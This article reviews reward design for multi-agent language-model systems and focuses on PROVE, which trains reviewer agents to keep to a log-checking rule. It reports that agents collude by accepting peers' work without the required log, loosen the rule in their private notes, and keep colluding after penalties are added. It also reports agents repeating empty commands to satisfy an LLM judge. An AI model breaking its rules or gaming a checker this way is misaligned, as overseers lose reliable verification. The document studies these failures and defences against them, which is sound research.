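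The coding workflow rewards improvement in the share of tests passed. A planner and a coder produce a program, a reflector comments on the test results, and the planner and coder try again, for up to three rounds. If the three programs pass 40%, 70% and 60% of the tests, the first planner and coder outputs receive a reward of 0.40. The first reflection and the second planner and coder outputs receive 0.30, and the second reflection and the third planner and coder outputs receive −0.10.

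The first test score is fixed before the reflector writes anything, so subtracting it passes Ben-Gal and Tong's test. The subtraction also stops the reflector from earning credit for a program that was already good. But a reflector that wrote the corrected program itself would earn as much as one that only explained the bug. With three Qwen3-8B models, training raised the share of problems on which the final program passed every test from 29.0% to 73.8%. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the separate rewards worked better than a shared one.

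### The case against blaming one role

*MRC-MMAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues for rewarding the whole run. One vision-language model searches for evidence and answers a question about an image. Under another prompt, the same model inspects the evidence without seeing the correct answer, and either accepts its first answer or requests one more attempt. The total reward is 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for correct formatting and up to 0.2 for how well the inspection and revision went. Every token in every role receives the same advantage. The table assumes correct formatting.

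| First answer | Inspector's decision | Final answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Send back | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Send back | Right | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Send back | Wrong | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Accept | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Right | Send back | Wrong | 0.1 |

Another option is to update only the role that seems responsible, such as the inspector when it rejects a right answer. Wang and colleagues object that the roles affect one another. The inspector may have had good reason to reject the answer because the solver collected too little evidence, and updating only the inspector would not correct the solver. They also show that choosing which role to update based on what happened in the run generally changes the average update. Ben-Gal and Tong find a similar bias when only the chosen agent is rewarded.

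This is a good argument against using outcomes to pick one role to update, but not against role rewards in general. Tango, for example, scores both the solver and the verifier on every attempt, without needing to determine which one was responsible.

Rewarding the whole run gives a wrong first answer that the model later corrects the same 1.0 as a right first answer that the inspector accepts. The model could therefore write a careless first answer, reject it and answer carefully on the second attempt without losing reward. Training made its first answers more accurate, so there is no sign that it did this. But on FVQA, a set of questions about images, 57.2% of the 7B model's first answers were right and the inspector sent 60.4% of answers back, so it must have rejected a right answer on at least 17.6% of the questions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 5.3% for wrong inspection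 decisions.

On the same benchmark, a single solver trained with GRPO scored 58.3%. The three-role system scored 62.3% with rewards only for the final answer and formatting, and 64.0% once Wang and colleagues added the reward for inspection and revision. Most of the improvement over the single solver therefore came without that extra reward.

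## Agents that check each other's work: PROVE

A reviewer rewarded only for outcomes can do well without reviewing anything, as long as the work it receives is usually right. *PROVE* (November 2026) studies this problem in pairs of agents that do tasks and then review each other's work. Its remedy is to reward a reviewer for following a checking procedure.

They used a ten-episode game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had introduced earlier in 2026. In each episode, both agents solve a task of their own, such as analysing code or searching data. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its peer's tool calls. But each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000, so the rule always requires rejection. In a second version of the game, agents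 can send whole logs.

After each episode, the pair earns 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Each agent also learns whether its verdict was right and writes a private note that it can read in later episodes. In the version with the message limit, an episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

### Why blind acceptance pays

Suppose the peer's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. The untrained model solves about 86% of its tasks, so accepting its work earns an average of 8.6 points and rejecting it earns 1.4. Over ten episodes, two agents that follow the rule would collect about 28 points, while two that accept everything would collect about 172.

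The agents' instructions are to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the extra points don't excuse breaking the rule. Unlike the self-collusion that Code-A1 warns about, this collusion doesn't require either agent to make the other's job easier, because each agent earns more by accepting, whatever the other does.

Designers could keep the outcome reward and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. Rejecting without the log then pays more only if

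λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The next table gives the average points in the original game and the value that λ would have to exceed.

| Share of work that is correct | Points for accepting | Points for rejecting | Minimum λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 86% | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

A penalty that works for one model can therefore be too small for a better one. But if λ is very high, a few rare faults dominate the training signal. GRPO also limits the effect of a large penalty. If one of four attempts incurs the penalty, that attempt's advantage can't fall below −1.73, however large λ is. And if none of the work in a group is faulty, GRPO reinforces any acceptances over rejections.

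### Learning from memory

The untrained model never accepts without the log in the first episode. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so later changes in its behaviour must come from the growing record in its context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning as behaviour that changes with a record of past attempts and rewards while the weights stay the same. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Is Enough* that language models gave better responses when the prompt contained their earlier responses with numerical scores.

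Here the agents learn from their scores to break the rule. An agent rejects, learns that its verdict was wrong, and writes a note that loosens the rule. In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote a loosening note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other note. As in role drift, the reviewer stops doing its job, but here its weights don't change.

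In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what keeps the behaviour going, using a version of the game with shorter conversations. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents after both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed each history with one change. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
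|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| A notice says that rewards have stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the 10-point penalty, accepting without the log scores at most zero and rejecting scores at least zero, so rejecting never scores lower, whatever the value of p. Most pairs accepted anyway. The incentive explains how the behaviour starts, but the agents' record of past episodes can sustain it after the incentive reverses.

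Even with the record, the colluding agents did not accept everything. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, they read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

### A reward for following the rule

PROVE trains the model's weights so that it keeps to the rule despite the same memory and feedback. During training, the agents still see the game's points, but the updates use a different reward for each verdict:

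| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

A program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and requiring at least 99% of them to appear exactly in the peer's messages. Without the log, rejecting always earns 1 more than accepting, so designers don't need to estimate p or choose a penalty. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without the log, so the reward doesn't favour rejecting everything.

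The other calls to the model have rewards too:

- **Message:** the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, because a message affects what the peer can check.
- **Private note:** the reward for the agent's next verdict.
- **Task work:** +1 if the agent's own answer is right and −1 otherwise.

The trainer compares each call with the same call in other runs of the same tasks. Suppose that three of four runs contain one acceptance without the log and the fourth contains two. If each run received a single total reward, the rewards would be −1, −1, −1 and −2, and GRPO would give everything in the first three runs an advantage of +0.58, including their rule-breaking acceptances. PROVE never gives such an acceptance a positive advantage, because −1 is the lowest reward a verdict can get.

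The separate reward for task work protects the agent's other role, which uses the same weights. The researchers also trained a version without this reward and compared the models after four updates in six-episode games with the message limit.

| Model | Collusive episodes (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 85.8 |
| PROVE without the task reward | 25.0 | 80.8 |
| PROVE | 8.3 | 86.7 |

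Rewarding only the reviewing seems to have made the model worse at its own tasks. The two trained versions differ by seven tasks out of 120, with one training run each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Results on new tasks

The full training run used Qwen3.6-27B and 192 six-episode games. The researchers then tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. With the message limit, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. In the last four episodes of each sequence, which went beyond the length of the training games, it fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

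Across both versions of the game, task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so the drop is not statistically significant, but a true loss of a few points remains possible.

The trained agents faced more pressure to loosen the rule because they rejected work more often. With the message limit, they rejected correct work 164 times, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, and each time the feedback told them they were wrong. After that feedback, 32% of their notes loosened the rule, compared with 78% before training. When they did write such a note, they accepted work without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. The researchers identified loosening notes by keywords, so these percentages are approximate.

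The training also worked when the other agent was untrained. A trained reviewer paired with an untrained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. The untrained partner still did so in 69.0% of its verdicts. One trained agent can therefore prevent most mutual acceptance, but it doesn't fix its partner's reviewing.

Three more tests changed the wording of the rule or the message limit, in six-episode games.

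| Change | Collusion before training (%) | Collusion after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 characters per message | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 400 characters per message | 51.7 | 1.7 |

In all three tests, the rule still required the complete log, and the log still couldn't arrive. An agent that follows whatever rule it reads would pass, but so would one that has learned always to demand a complete log. Testing with a rule that allows summaries would distinguish them. Cahyono gave such a rule to untrained agents that had mostly rejected until then, and they accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. PROVE did not try this with its trained model.

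This evidence also comes from a single preprint, with one full training run in one kind of game. The confidence intervals reflect variation between task sequences, but not between training runs.

### Where the extra rejections came from

The share of faulty work that reviewers rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but the improvement in finding errors looks smaller when the paper's percentages are converted into counts.

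| Verdicts | Untrained | PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| With the message limit: faulty work rejected | 5 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| With the message limit: correct work rejected | 50 of 174 | 164 of 174 |
| Logs can be sent: faulty work rejected | 8 of 26 | 13 of 28 |

Of the 25 additional rejections, 20 came from games where the rule requires agents to reject everything. In those games, the share of verdicts that matched the truth fell from 64.5% to 17.5%. This is the intended result if "reject" means "I could not verify this", but it is a poor result if the designers need to know which work is wrong. Where agents could send logs, the share of faulty work rejected rose only from 31% to 46%.

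### What a procedure can't guarantee

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives good reason to reward procedure as well as outcomes. It examined three models on simulated customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and task area, 27–78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as misstating a policy or ignoring a customer's request. A reward for the final result alone would still reinforce many of these runs. GPT-5 judged the violations and was also one of the models tested, so the exact figures call for some caution.

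But a reviewer can follow a procedure perfectly and still approve faulty work if the evidence it requires can't reveal the fault. *PRIME* (2026), which describes a system for checking reports against required evidence, acknowledges that its authorisation step compares the recorded evidence with the rules, "not with the world".

The program that enforces the rule can also fail to recognise a complete log. When agents could send logs, 36.4% of the trained model's acceptances counted as "without the log" followed a complete log in a slightly different format. PROVE's reward would penalise these acceptances even though the reviewer had the evidence.

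A reviewer can also receive evidence without using it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents that learn to call tools but give answers that don't depend on what the tools return. PROVE's reward allows something similar. Once the complete log arrives, a reviewer that accepts without reading it earns 2p − 1 on average, or 0.72 when p is 0.86. Careful reading could raise this to 1, but the reviewer already gets most of the reward without it.

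The results suggest that the trained agents were still weak at reading logs. They received 117 complete logs and accepted the work in 108 cases, including seven in which it was faulty. They rejected the other nine. Even if all nine were faulty, the agents accepted 7 of the 16 faulty pieces whose complete logs they had.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewarded software agents partly for completing the stages of a workflow, and a language model judged whether they met some of the requirements. Without penalties for empty actions, the agents learned to satisfy the judge by repeating pointless commands. Agents trained this way solved 49.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for agents trained with the penalties.

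Planted faults could give reviewers more reason to read the evidence. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) analyses a related problem in blockchains, the verifier's dilemma. If checking takes effort and almost all work is valid, a fixed penalty for missing a fault can't make checking worthwhile. Some blockchain designs therefore insert deliberate errors and reward verifiers for finding them. Under PROVE's reward, a reviewer that accepts everything with a complete log would earn nothing on average if half of that work were faulty. The designers would know where the planted faults were, so they could also measure how many the reviewer found.
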